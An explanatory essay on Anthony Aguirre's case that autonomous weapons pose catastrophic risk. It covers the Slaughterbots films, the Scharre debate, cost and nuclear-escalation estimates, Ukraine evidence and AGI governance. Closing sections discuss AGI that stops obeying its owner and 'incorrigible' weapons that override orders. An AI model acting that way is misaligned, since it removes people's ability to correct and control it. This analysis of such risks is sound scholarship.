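# Anthony Aguirre's case for treating autonomous weapons as a catastrophic and existential risk

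## Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute and the Slaughterbots films

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the president and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence. He founded it in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. In November 2020 Aguirre posted an essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good. Many of its readers give priority to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to catastrophic risks, which threaten death on a global scale but fall short of that. Aguirre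 wanted them to take up autonomous weapons as well. FLI had by then been campaigning against such weapons for five years, and the campaign's best-known product was the short film *Slaughterbots*.

FLI's *Our people* lists Aguirre as President and CEO and Tegmark as Founder and Chair, though older documents give them other titles. Scripps News also calls Aguirre CEO in *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). His biography on FLI's site has the same title at the top but "Executive Director" in the text below, which is presumably out of date.

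An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, though states have not agreed on a single definition. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides what to attack. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked with FLI on the issue for years, uses chess to explain the difference in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). A chess programmer writes the code and starts the program, but the program picks the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, an autonomous weapon acts on what its camera picks up, which its operator could not know when sending it off. Some missile defences also fire without waiting for a person, but Russell excludes them from his case because their targets are missiles. FLI's campaign has likewise aimed mainly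 at anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed to attack people. Aguirre's essay acknowledges that campaigners hold a range of views about machines built to fight other machines.

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. They first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and a working group on the subject, the Group of Governmental Experts, first met in November 2017. FLI and Russell released their film that same week.

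### The film of 2017

Russell came up with the idea for the film out of frustration. In an interview with Lucien Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled a very senior US defence official telling him, in all seriousness, that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell had been trying to warn about a different risk, that if weapons need no pilots, one person can launch as many as they can get. He thought a film would make this clear after talks and briefings had failed to.

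*Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes. It opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, on stage with a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and dodges attempts to catch it. The drone blows a hole in a mannequin's skull with a small shaped charge, which directs its explosive force one way. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order will kill half a city. In the rest of the film, unidentified attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and then students at universities in several countries. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the film only combines existing technologies and that there is still time, though not much, to prevent this future.

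Russell presented the film at the CCW in Geneva, at an event for delegates hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups. Cussins (2017) reported on the event for FLI in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*. More than 70 countries took part in that week's meeting. By Russell's account, the Russian ambassador demanded to know why they were discussing science fiction, and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's own colleagues in AI, however, thought the film's sales pitch was real. Russell reads their error as a sign of how far the technology had come by 2017. He may be right, but the error also reflects the quality of the special effects. No drone flew on set, and even the one in the executive's hand is computer graphics.

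Estimates of how many people saw *Slaughterbots* vary widely. According to a critic of the film, it had over two million views within six weeks of release. Marks (2020), in *The Case for Killer Robots*, put the YouTube count at more than three million, and Blaxell (2022), in *Real Life Terminators*, put it at nearly three and a half million by August 2022. In a press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), FLI claimed over 70 million views, and awards at Cannes, without saying how it had counted the views. That figure can only be right if most people watched the film somewhere other than its YouTube page. Even the lower figure is a very large audience for a film about arms control. Russell also noticed, with some satisfaction, that newspapers began to illustrate the subject with stills from *Slaughterbots* instead of pictures of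 Terminators.

### The sequel, and a drone in Libya

FLI released the sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference. It passed two million views on YouTube in just over a week. The film shows a series of attacks on civilians in a world where armies and anyone with a grudge against a person or a population can use the weapons. It also includes a more definite request than the first film, citing a recommendation by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that looks after the law of war, for a new treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people.

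The institute also had a new argument. In *Special Newsletter*, FLI's announcement of the film, Jones (2021) wrote that critics had called the 2017 scenario unrealistic, but that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". In the press release, Tegmark referred to their "recent battlefield appearance". Neither text names the battlefield, though the case people were discussing that year was Libya.

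A 2021 report by UN investigators on the Libyan civil war covered the Kargu-2, a drone from a Turkish manufacturer with ties to the government. The drone is about the size of a dinner plate, flies at up to 90 miles an hour and carries about three pounds of explosive. According to Russell's summary of the report, Kargus autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating members of one faction in 2020. "Autonomously" is Russell's own word, and the words he quotes from the UN could also describe a drone with a pilot. *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021) was more careful, even though it called for a ban. It said autonomous weapons "may have killed" people for the first time. The UN report can support little more than that "may", and FLI left the word out.

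Even if the Kargu-2 did choose its own targets in Libya, it differs from the drones in the films. It carries enough explosive to destroy vehicles, roughly 450 times the three grams that Russell reckons a palm-sized drone would need to kill someone, and nobody has described the Libyan attacks as a swarm picking faces out of a crowd. "Slaughterbot" began as the name of the tiny machine in the 2017 film, but the Future of Life Institute now uses it for autonomous weapons of any size that kill people. Slaughterbots in this wider sense may well have appeared in Libya, though the kind shown in the film had not appeared anywhere. The UN report is therefore a reasonable answer to the Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years, but it does little to answer the most careful critic of the first film, who had never doubted that someone could build the machine.

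### Scharre's objections and the reply

That critic was Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. From 2009 to 2012 he had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. His article *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 22 December, less than six weeks after the film. He wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He granted that the technology on screen was plausible but dismissed nearly everything else as "malarkey", a line that Marks quotes with approval. According to Scharre, the plot assumes that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists,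 and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints these four assumptions in full.

Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'". They answered Scharre's article point by point, but disagreed with him mainly about scale. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction whose numbers a user can increase at will. They added that Scharre's doubts about a ban did not fit the historical record of such bans, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer was wishful thinking. Russell had already given Crowder many of his reasons at the start of December, before Scharre's critique appeared, and the interview and the critique directly conflict on several points.

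Russell argued that a government could mass-produce miniature armed drones without a research breakthrough. His group could take a few months to build a drone that flies into a building, finds a particular person by face recognition and hands over a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce a miniature, armed version in less than two years, partly because a weapon that works half the time is good enough, while a self-driving car has to be much more reliable. Scharre could accept all of this, since he disputed that governments would choose to do it. Russell cites a precedent relevant to that choice. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become a cheap and widespread means of extermination, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969. Russell therefore hopes that Washington will come round to a ban on autonomous weapons. The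 precedent also gives Scharre some support, because it shows a great power deciding that it was better off without a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But the United States renounced biological weapons only after developing them, and it would be unwise to rely on governments developing autonomous weapons and then giving them up.

Scharre and Russell disagreed more sharply over defences. Scharre wrote that countermeasures to small drones "aren't even hypothetical" and that the US government was working on ways to shoot them down, jam them, fry their electronics, hack them and catch them in nets. He said something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film, and he proposed several layers of defence against the larger drones that blast holes in walls to let the small ones in. Russell said he knew of no defence that worked, though he had no knowledge of classified work. He said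 the US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large fixed-wing drone at a time, if it stayed on the target long enough, and that designers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Friendly swarms might fight hostile ones, he said, but they would need to be in place almost everywhere in advance.

How well these defenses work depends largely on what they are protecting. A military base can put up wire and jammers and keep crews on watch. A university campus can do little of that, and a crowd in the street can do none of it. Many of the people who die in the film are students. Chicken wire is a good answer to the claim that the drones are unstoppable, but a rather poor one to the claim that they would make ordinary life dangerous. Scharre's list is more persuasive for war between armies, and the war in Ukraine has since provided a long record to test it against.

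Scharre argued that governments can keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands, but in the same article he wrote that nothing can keep the underlying technology from them, because hobby drones are already everywhere. He compared these drones to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. The two claims are consistent if crude home-made devices are different from factory-made weapons, and Russell made the same distinction. He told Crowder that a group building a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, since human pilots were still better at it. Autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands of drones, when there are no longer enough pilots. Both men therefore expected small, home-made attacks, but they disagreed about whether terrorists would get factory-made weapons and what a treaty could do about it. Russell's model was the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for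 chemical weapons are easy to find, yet nobody mass-produces them, which he attributed partly to the requirement that chemical companies check who their customers are and report large orders. Scharre objected, correctly, that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons, but Russell had not claimed that it would. Scharre's better objection was that a ban might not cover the drones in the film, because they are fairly discriminate and hit the people they are sent to hit.

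Scharre (2018) returned to the size of terrorist attacks in his last contribution, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, in February 2018. Within a few weeks of each other, attackers had sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre expected more attacks like these, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate as a swarm. He still thought it unlikely that such groups would reach a scale that could be called mass destruction. The cases he chose fit his view, since 13 drones are about a thousandth of the number at which Russell himself thought autonomy begins to matter.

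How far apart the two sides were depends largely on which version of FLI's claim is considered. Russell told Crowder that autonomous weapons "automatically" turn into weapons of mass destruction. The joint reply, a few weeks later, said only that it was plausible that they could. In a later appeal for a ban in *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted by Futurism, a group of computer scientists and physicists linked to the film returned to the stronger claim, writing that they "inevitably" will. The weaker claim is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the weapons not needing pilots. The stronger claim also requires that somebody order the weapons in enormous numbers and that somebody else fail to stop them. Scharre questioned both of these steps, and an argument about autonomy alone cannot establish them.

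In the same rejoinder, Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technologically feasible can still disagree deeply about how the technology will play out. He thought the reasons had as much to do with politics and the behaviour of institutions as with engineering. In April 2018, Swiss government researchers confirmed one point on which the two sides agreed. They tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model of a human head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of survival. Scharre's account of the dispute is mostly right, but defences were partly an engineering question, and the two sides disagreed even about the state of defences in 2017.

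The argument stayed civil, and the Future of Life Institute invited Scharre onto its podcast in March 2020. They discussed, among other topics, whether success in regulating autonomous weapons matters for the long-term problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Scharre still does not support a general ban. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called a total ban unrealistic, given what militaries stand to gain from these weapons, and argued for more specific limits.

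### Aguirre's own part

Aguirre's documented contribution is the January 2018 reply, which he signed as one of four authors. There is no record of which passages he wrote.

Aguirre does not appear in Russell's accounts of how the first film came about. Russell wrote a one-page treatment, then met the effects company Space Digital, which could produce it. He estimates that little of the treatment survived the company's rewriting. The sales presentation, the part most viewers remember, was entirely the company's idea, and he thinks the title came from the production team too. FLI provided money once the script was more or less settled. As a founder of the institute, Aguirre may have had a say in that grant, but Russell does not mention who made the decision. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, credited the film to Russell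 in conjunction with FLI and named nobody else.

Other people again spoke publicly for the sequel. The press release quotes Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky, who then led FLI's work on autonomous weapons, and Jones lists the same two, with Russell, as the people FLI interviewed about the ideas behind the film. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that Aguirre endorses every line of the films or the unhedged 2021 statement about the battlefield. In 2018 he put his name to the narrower claim that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction and that a ban could help prevent this. In the 2020 essay, he explains why he thinks so and why he thinks it should concern people whose main worry is human extinction.

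## The argument that autonomous weapons could kill on a mass scale and widen wars

Aguirre had a strong impression that many effective altruists thought autonomous weapons unimportant, though he had never seen anyone argue this in detail. He guessed they believed that the weapons might do more good than harm, that nobody could stop them anyway, or that somebody else should deal with the problem. He signed his reply alone, but wrote most of it as "we" and presented its conclusions as FLI's as well as his own. He thanked FLI staff, especially Jared Brown and Emilia Javorsky, for feedback.

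*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* makes three arguments. One is that controlling autonomous weapons would be practice for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The other two are about the weapons themselves, and either could be true without the other. Aguirre argues that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, and that autonomous weapons in general make war more likely, including nuclear war.

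Aguirre leaves out cyberweapons and software that only helps people make decisions, and sorts the rest by what they attack: people, vehicles and buildings with people in them, or other autonomous weapons. Lethal anti-personnel weapons worry him most, since they can kill civilians as easily as soldiers, and in large numbers. Weapons against vehicles worry him less, because their targets are more likely to be military and any mass damage would fall on an army. Weapons against other autonomous weapons range from ship defences, which nobody wants to ban, to missile shields good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. When a reader objected that a weapon built for military vehicles could also hit civilian ones, Aguirre agreed but expected people to use anti-tank weapons mostly on tanks.

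### Four hundred dollars a death

"Weapon of mass destruction" usually means a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Aguirre instead defines it as a weapon that lets one person directly kill many people with very little supporting organisation. Guns, tanks and aircraft don't qualify, because killing ten times as many people with them takes roughly ten times as many attackers. He considered defining the term by physical destruction, but chemical weapons leave buildings standing. He also considered defining it by indiscriminate killing, but a biological weapon that harmed only one group of people would surely still count.

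Aguirre's definition is reasonable, but it sets no minimum number of deaths, so a weapon can qualify without coming anywhere near a nuclear bomb. To argue that the numbers could be comparable, he estimates a cost. He supposes that mass production could bring the price of a slaughterbot down to $100, doubles this to cover delivery, and assumes that half of the weapons fail:

($100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = $400 per death

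Killing 100,000 people would therefore cost $40 million. For comparison, Aguirre cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people and injure 400,000. He puts the cost of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. He concludes that slaughterbots would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons and far cheaper to develop.

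Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers on global catastrophic risk, checked this comparison in a 2022 book chapter and found nuclear weapons cheaper than Aguirre had suggested. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads $48.5 million. If each of those warheads killed 200,000 people, the missile would cost about $80 per death, a fifth of Aguirre's figure. The researchers concluded that swarms would be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Their prices for nuclear weapons leave out development, which existing nuclear powers paid for long ago, so Aguirre's comparison works better for a country without nuclear weapons.

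Aguirre also thinks people are more likely to use these weapons than nuclear ones because they are selective. An attacker could spare children and the wounded, and could take a city without ruining it. But an attacker could also target an ethnic group or people named on a list. Aguirre expects that attackers would have fewer moral qualms about mass killing if they could choose victims who supposedly deserve to die. This point about selectivity is more original than the rest of his argument and doesn't depend on the $400 figure. In the comments, he added that victims would find it harder to tell who had attacked them.

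### The sceptic's reply, and the evidence from Ukraine

The longest criticism came from a commenter who was almost certainly Kyle Bogosian, since he referred to an earlier post of his own and his arguments match those in Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017). The commenter doubted that cheap drones could kill civilians in such numbers. He argued that they have a short range, most people are indoors, word of an attack would spread quickly, and defences would improve along with the drones. Like Scharre, he doubted that terrorists would get such weapons from an army, and he thought that building hundreds of thousands of them would be far too big an industrial project for terrorists.

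Aguirre called this "highly speculative" because it assumed that attackers would make little progress while defenders protected every soft target. Even then, he argued, the defences and the fear would be a heavy burden. He largely agreed about terrorists but thought small states were the far greater danger, because they could buy the weapons from manufacturers, and weapons sold to states sometimes reach other groups. The commenter replied that anyone who imagines progress in attack should imagine progress in defence too. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which would progress faster, and neither man had evidence on that.

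Maas and his colleagues had also doubted that anyone could make enough of the weapons, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. But Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine alone allocated about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026. A middle-sized country at war can evidently acquire drones on this scale, though terrorists still couldn't. The average price is more than 3,000 euros per drone, but that covers everything Ukraine buys, including much larger drones than Aguirre had in mind.

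A figure from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, is closer to his estimate. Its *What happens when war gets automated?*, written by Matt Lerner in 2026, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000 and describes this as "almost there". His estimate is within a factor of three of that figure, which is good for an estimate made in 2020. Other figures suggest a larger gap. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety writing in the newsletter *AI Frontiers*, gives $500 as the price of a typical attack drone and says that 75% of some types never reach their targets. On those numbers, each hit costs $2,000, excluding the pilot's pay.

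If every attack needs a person at the controls, the weapon is not a weapon of mass destruction in Aguirre's sense, however cheap it is. Choussat writes that people still fly most small drones in Ukraine directly and hand over only the last stretch to software. Ukrainian forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, out of about two million that the country produced. Even these are rarely autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own from start to finish. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that they still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

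In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be on the battlefield within a few years. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as next year.

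Some autonomous weapons exist. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December 2026 says that certain Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on 2 December. The guidance may have covered only navigation, so it is unclear whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own targets. Founders Pledge calls slaughterbots "a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields", which goes well beyond this evidence. It also mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires, which would be close to what the film shows. Its example from Gaza, where AI helped the Israeli military choose targets much faster, involves the kind of decision-making software that Aguirre left out.

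Choussat argues that performance on the battlefield is a poor guide to how soon drones could be used for mass killing. A drone at the front has to tell friend from enemy, but one meant to kill civilians indiscriminately does not. He therefore thinks autonomous weapons of mass destruction need no new technology and could arrive before armies trust drones to fight alone. If he is right, the slow progress of autonomy in Ukraine is weak evidence that such weapons are far off. He expects them to appeal less to the United States or China than to weaker states that want to deter a superpower without nuclear weapons.

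Choussat's version also drops part of Aguirre's argument. Aguirre thought people would use these weapons more readily because they are selective, but Choussat's weapon kills anyone it finds and would presumably meet the same moral resistance as a chemical weapon. Choussat writes that ethics and military opportunity cost are bigger obstacles to such weapons than engineering is, and that most countries have little motive to build them. These points again raise Paul Scharre's earlier question of whether governments would choose to mass-produce them.

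### More wars, and the nuclear calculation

Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons could widen wars even if they aren't weapons of mass destruction. He expects assassination and terrorism to become easier once the killer needs little skill and takes little risk, and societies react very strongly to both. He notes that the September 11 attacks ended up costing trillions of dollars. He also expects governments to use force abroad more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers and kill fewer bystanders. Major powers could lose a military lead built on decades of spending, because autonomous weapons improve as fast as software does. He worries most that opposing machines might start or escalate a war by accident.

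In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) support Aguirre on the use of force. They argue that an aggressor that loses machines instead of soldiers faces less political backlash, which makes invasions of weak countries easier to justify at home and small clashes between strong ones more likely. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons harm no more civilians than ordinary war does, and still expect more wars, and more still as the weapons improve. Their reasoning about incentives is careful, but they did not measure whether countries with such weapons start more wars.

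Bogosian tried to quantify the same effect in 2017. Assuming that half of those killed in war are civilians, he calculated that robots would raise total casualties only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines as more than a third of a war's total burden. He thought robots could either raise or lower casualties. He also pointed out that remote-controlled weapons spare soldiers just as well. Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote, saying that human-piloted drones would give the United States most of the same advantages. This concession matters more than he suggests, because a ban on autonomy would then leave much of the temptation to go to war in place.

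Aguirre estimates how many expected deaths autonomous weapons could cause by making nuclear war more likely. He assumes that a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year, and cites estimates of 0.5 to 20% for the probability of one over the next few decades. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise that probability by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. The low estimate is 1 billion × 0.5% × 10%, or 500,000 expected deaths. The high estimate is about 140 million, which he rounds to 150 million.

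He compares this with the soldiers whom machines could save. Suppose a war fought by people would kill N soldiers and has a probability P of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. Expected deaths are then N + PM. If machines replace the soldiers and the probability rises to Q, expected deaths are QM. The difference, after a reader's correction to Aguirre's formula, is (Q − P)M − N. Replacing the soldiers therefore costs lives whenever

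Q − P > N ÷ M

If machines save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people, the machines cause more expected deaths than they prevent if they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than one in 80,000, or 0.00125 percentage points.

The commenter thought Aguirre was undercounting the lives saved. Wars involving states were killing 87,000 people a year, and if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades, counting civilians as well as soldiers. This raises the break-even point to about 0.016 percentage points, which is still tiny. The commenter's estimate of lives saved exceeds the 500,000 at the bottom of Aguirre's range. But when he used middle values of 4 billion deaths and a 10% probability, he got 40 million expected deaths, and he accepted that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than the direct effects he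 had counted.

The commenter disputed the 10% rise that Aguirre assumes. Aguirre gives reasons to expect some increase, but none of them supports 10% or any other specific number. The commenter suspected that the effect could run the other way, because a clash that destroys only machines leaves fewer dead to avenge. Bogosian had made the same point in his 2017 post, arguing that a country can accept compensation for lost machinery but not for lost soldiers. The break-even rule is just as sensitive to a decrease. If autonomous weapons lowered the probability of nuclear war by 0.00125 percentage points, they would save 50,000 lives in expectation, in addition to the soldiers' lives. The arithmetic gives good reason to care whether these weapons make nuclear war more or less likely, but it cannot show which effect they have.

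The commenter also asked how leaders could see autonomous weapons as safe to use if the weapons were so likely to cause escalation. Leaders could do so if they misjudge the danger, as they often have, but Aguirre's argument then depends on their continuing to misjudge it.

The war in Ukraine fits some of these claims better than others. Cheap drones have upset the balance of power, much as Aguirre predicted, and Choussat credits them with letting Ukraine and Iran blunt the conventional forces of much stronger opponents. But people fly most of the small drones, so this shift is due more to low prices than to autonomy. Drones have also not spared many soldiers so far. They cause 80% of casualties by Choussat's figure, and carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes according to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas,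 2026). Ukraine has taken a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, so replacing soldiers is possible, but the commenter's saving of a quarter looks optimistic while both sides still send people to the front.

Ukrainian drones have also struck deep inside Russia for years without provoking a nuclear attack. This is mildly encouraging, but one war provides very little evidence about a change of a percentage point or less.

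### Catastrophe and extinction

The number of deaths that counts as a global catastrophe is a matter of convention, and Maas and his co-authors set the threshold at a million within a few years and across several regions of the world. They judged that swarms were unlikely to reach it in the near future, partly for industrial reasons and because states already have more destructive weapons. The second reason still holds, but the industrial ones have weakened. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million weapons. That is fewer than a quarter of the drones in Ukraine's 2026 budget, although most of those drones are not the kind of weapon he described.

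They saw much more danger in the link between AI and nuclear weapons, and described six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. Like Aguirre, they put weight on nuclear war, but much of their concern is with AI in and around nuclear command systems, which he leaves out. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* also looks beyond autonomous weapons, and says that they and military AI together have the "potential" to increase the risk factors for great-power war and nuclear instability.

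Extinction is much harder to reach. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, published two years before Aguirre's essay, drew up conditions under which drone swarms would become even a global catastrophic risk:

- AGI arrives late compared with narrower AI and with advances in manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than a dollar each.
- Defences lag behind.
- Military powers adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians.

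Aguirre's slaughterbot costs a hundred times too much to meet the price condition, and rapid AI progress since 2018 makes a long delay in AGI less likely. Turchin guessed that the chance of extinction through drone swarms was roughly 1%. He thought the swarms were much more likely to add to the damage of a world war and help bring down civilisation.

A nuclear war that killed billions would be a global catastrophe, but Aguirre does not show that it would end humanity. He agreed when a reader pointed out that experts disagree about nuclear winter, the long cooling that might follow such a war and ruin harvests.

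Another reader suggested that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's future without killing most people. A government that had them might no longer need its citizens' support, or soldiers willing to fire on those citizens. Many who study existential risk would count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Aguirre had noted that the weapons would make it easier for states to use violence against their own people, but he thought it unclear whether this would make those states more or less stable.

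## The argument that controlling these weapons is practice for controlling advanced AI

Aguirre's first argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020) is that governing autonomous weapons is "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". Of his arguments, this one depends least on how many people the weapons kill. Controlling AGI would require an agreement between rival powers, involving their armed forces and large companies, and he thought it very unlikely that the institutions for this would appear quickly or from nowhere. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), standards organisations and similar bodies already work on AI, but they tend to leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier. As a result, they get no practice with the questions that would matter most in a race for AGI.

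Aguirre argued that controlling autonomous weapons would give governments this practice, and he thought they could succeed. He cites a poll of AI researchers on the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, in which avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons won more support than any other principle. In a public survey, 61% opposed the weapons and 22% favoured them. He acknowledges that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for that survey, and that people's opinions may change easily. Few strong lobby groups supported the weapons in 2020, which also made success more likely.

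### How close the parallels are

Aguirre lists seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI, and discusses racing in the most detail. A company or country that believes coming second would be a disaster will neglect safety to come first. He writes that arms races are easy to lose and hard to win, because a country loses if it falls behind or if the competition leaves everyone in more danger.

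This parallel is strong, although falling behind would matter much less with drones than with AGI. A country whose drones are a year out of date can buy better ones or work on its defences. In *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) describes military leaders who fear that the first country to get AGI could gain an insurmountable advantage. A government that believes this has far more reason to cheat on an agreement about AGI than on one about drones, so a drone treaty would test an easier version of the problem.

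Unpredictability and loss of control are another strong parallel, and Aguirre explains in some detail how they would arise. The other parallels are weaker. He considers secrecy likely in both cases, but a workshop that assembles drones is much easier to hide than the data centres that train the largest AI models. He also thinks that in both cases it is unclear who is responsible when a machine causes harm. He calls it "a deep moral error" to let machines decide to kill, but grants that such concerns are not the most important in terms of expected harm.

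Aguirre also writes that early versions of both technologies are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent. But competence creates a different danger in each case. A highly competent slaughterbot kills exactly the people its owner wants dead, while a highly competent AGI, on his account, may stop doing what its owner wants. Rules that keep weapons away from murderous owners would therefore do little about a system that disobeys everyone.

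The remaining two parallels are military and government involvement. Aguirre considers both inevitable for autonomous weapons, but for AGI he calls military involvement only "possible" and government involvement "likely". A critic on another forum where Aguirre had posted the essay thought there was a better than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services. He doubted that a treaty about warfare was the right tool in that case. Aguirre agreed that the work on weapons would then be less of a precedent and that bodies like the OECD would matter more, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities because nobody knew how AGI would arrive.

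That was a large concession. Five years later, Aguirre wrote that a few very large private companies were racing to build AGI with little outside oversight, which is close to the case in which he had said the dry run would be less valuable. But he thought that if a rival seemed about to succeed, a nuclear-armed state would try to seize or destroy the technology. Armed forces would then be involved, but in a crisis, with little time to apply anything they had learned from negotiating about drones.

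### Predictable to the user, unpredictable to the enemy

An army wants to know what its weapons will do: what they will attack, and under what conditions. This is already difficult, since a battlefield can easily present a weapon with something unlike anything in its training data. Aguirre's 2020 essay describes how the problem gets worse when autonomous weapons fight each other:

1. If the enemy can predict how a weapon will behave, the enemy can exploit it. Developers were already planning to defeat drone swarms by predicting their movements.
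2. Designers therefore have a reason to replace simple, clear rules with flexibility and improvisation, which also makes the weapon harder for its own user to predict.
3. Both sides also try to observe, decide and act faster than the other. A side that waits for a person's approval is at a disadvantage.
4. The weapons end up reacting to each other in ways that nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to step in.

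Human commanders have often stumbled into fighting even though they fully understood the stakes. Aguirre fears that armies would come to see the ability to hold back as a weakness. This is the mechanism behind the accidental escalation that worries him most, and the expected deaths from nuclear war depend partly on it.

The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks. Aguirre asked other researchers whether a system could be predictable to its owner and still safe from exploitation, or whether the two aims were "in hopeless tension". One reader compared the problem to computer security, where engineers treat any behaviour they don't understand as a flaw that an attacker may exploit, and use randomness only in a few well-understood places. For example, they choose a secret key at random but don't randomise the program that uses it. Armies similarly hide a plan from the enemy but not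 from their own officers. A drone could vary its route at random within limits that its user knows, while following fixed rules about what it may attack.

The third and fourth steps still hold despite this answer. A commander who understands his own weapons perfectly still does not know the enemy's rules, so he cannot predict what the two sets of machines will do when they meet. Good engineering on one side can't fix that, but an agreement between the two sides might. The same is true of speed, since neither side can safely slow down alone. This is a good reason to negotiate over autonomous weapons, and it applies to any rivals who hand decisions to fast AI systems, even unarmed ones.

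### Weapons that refuse orders

Suppose engineers program a weapon to obey the law of war, and its commander orders it to fire on prisoners. If the weapon can refuse, it must be able to judge an order and override the person who gave it. Its judgement will sometimes be wrong, so it may also refuse a lawful order. Aguirre worries that such weapons could become "incorrigible", meaning that people could no longer correct them. If the weapon cannot refuse, a leader can use it to commit an atrocity without having to find people willing to do it. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, and that protection would be lost.

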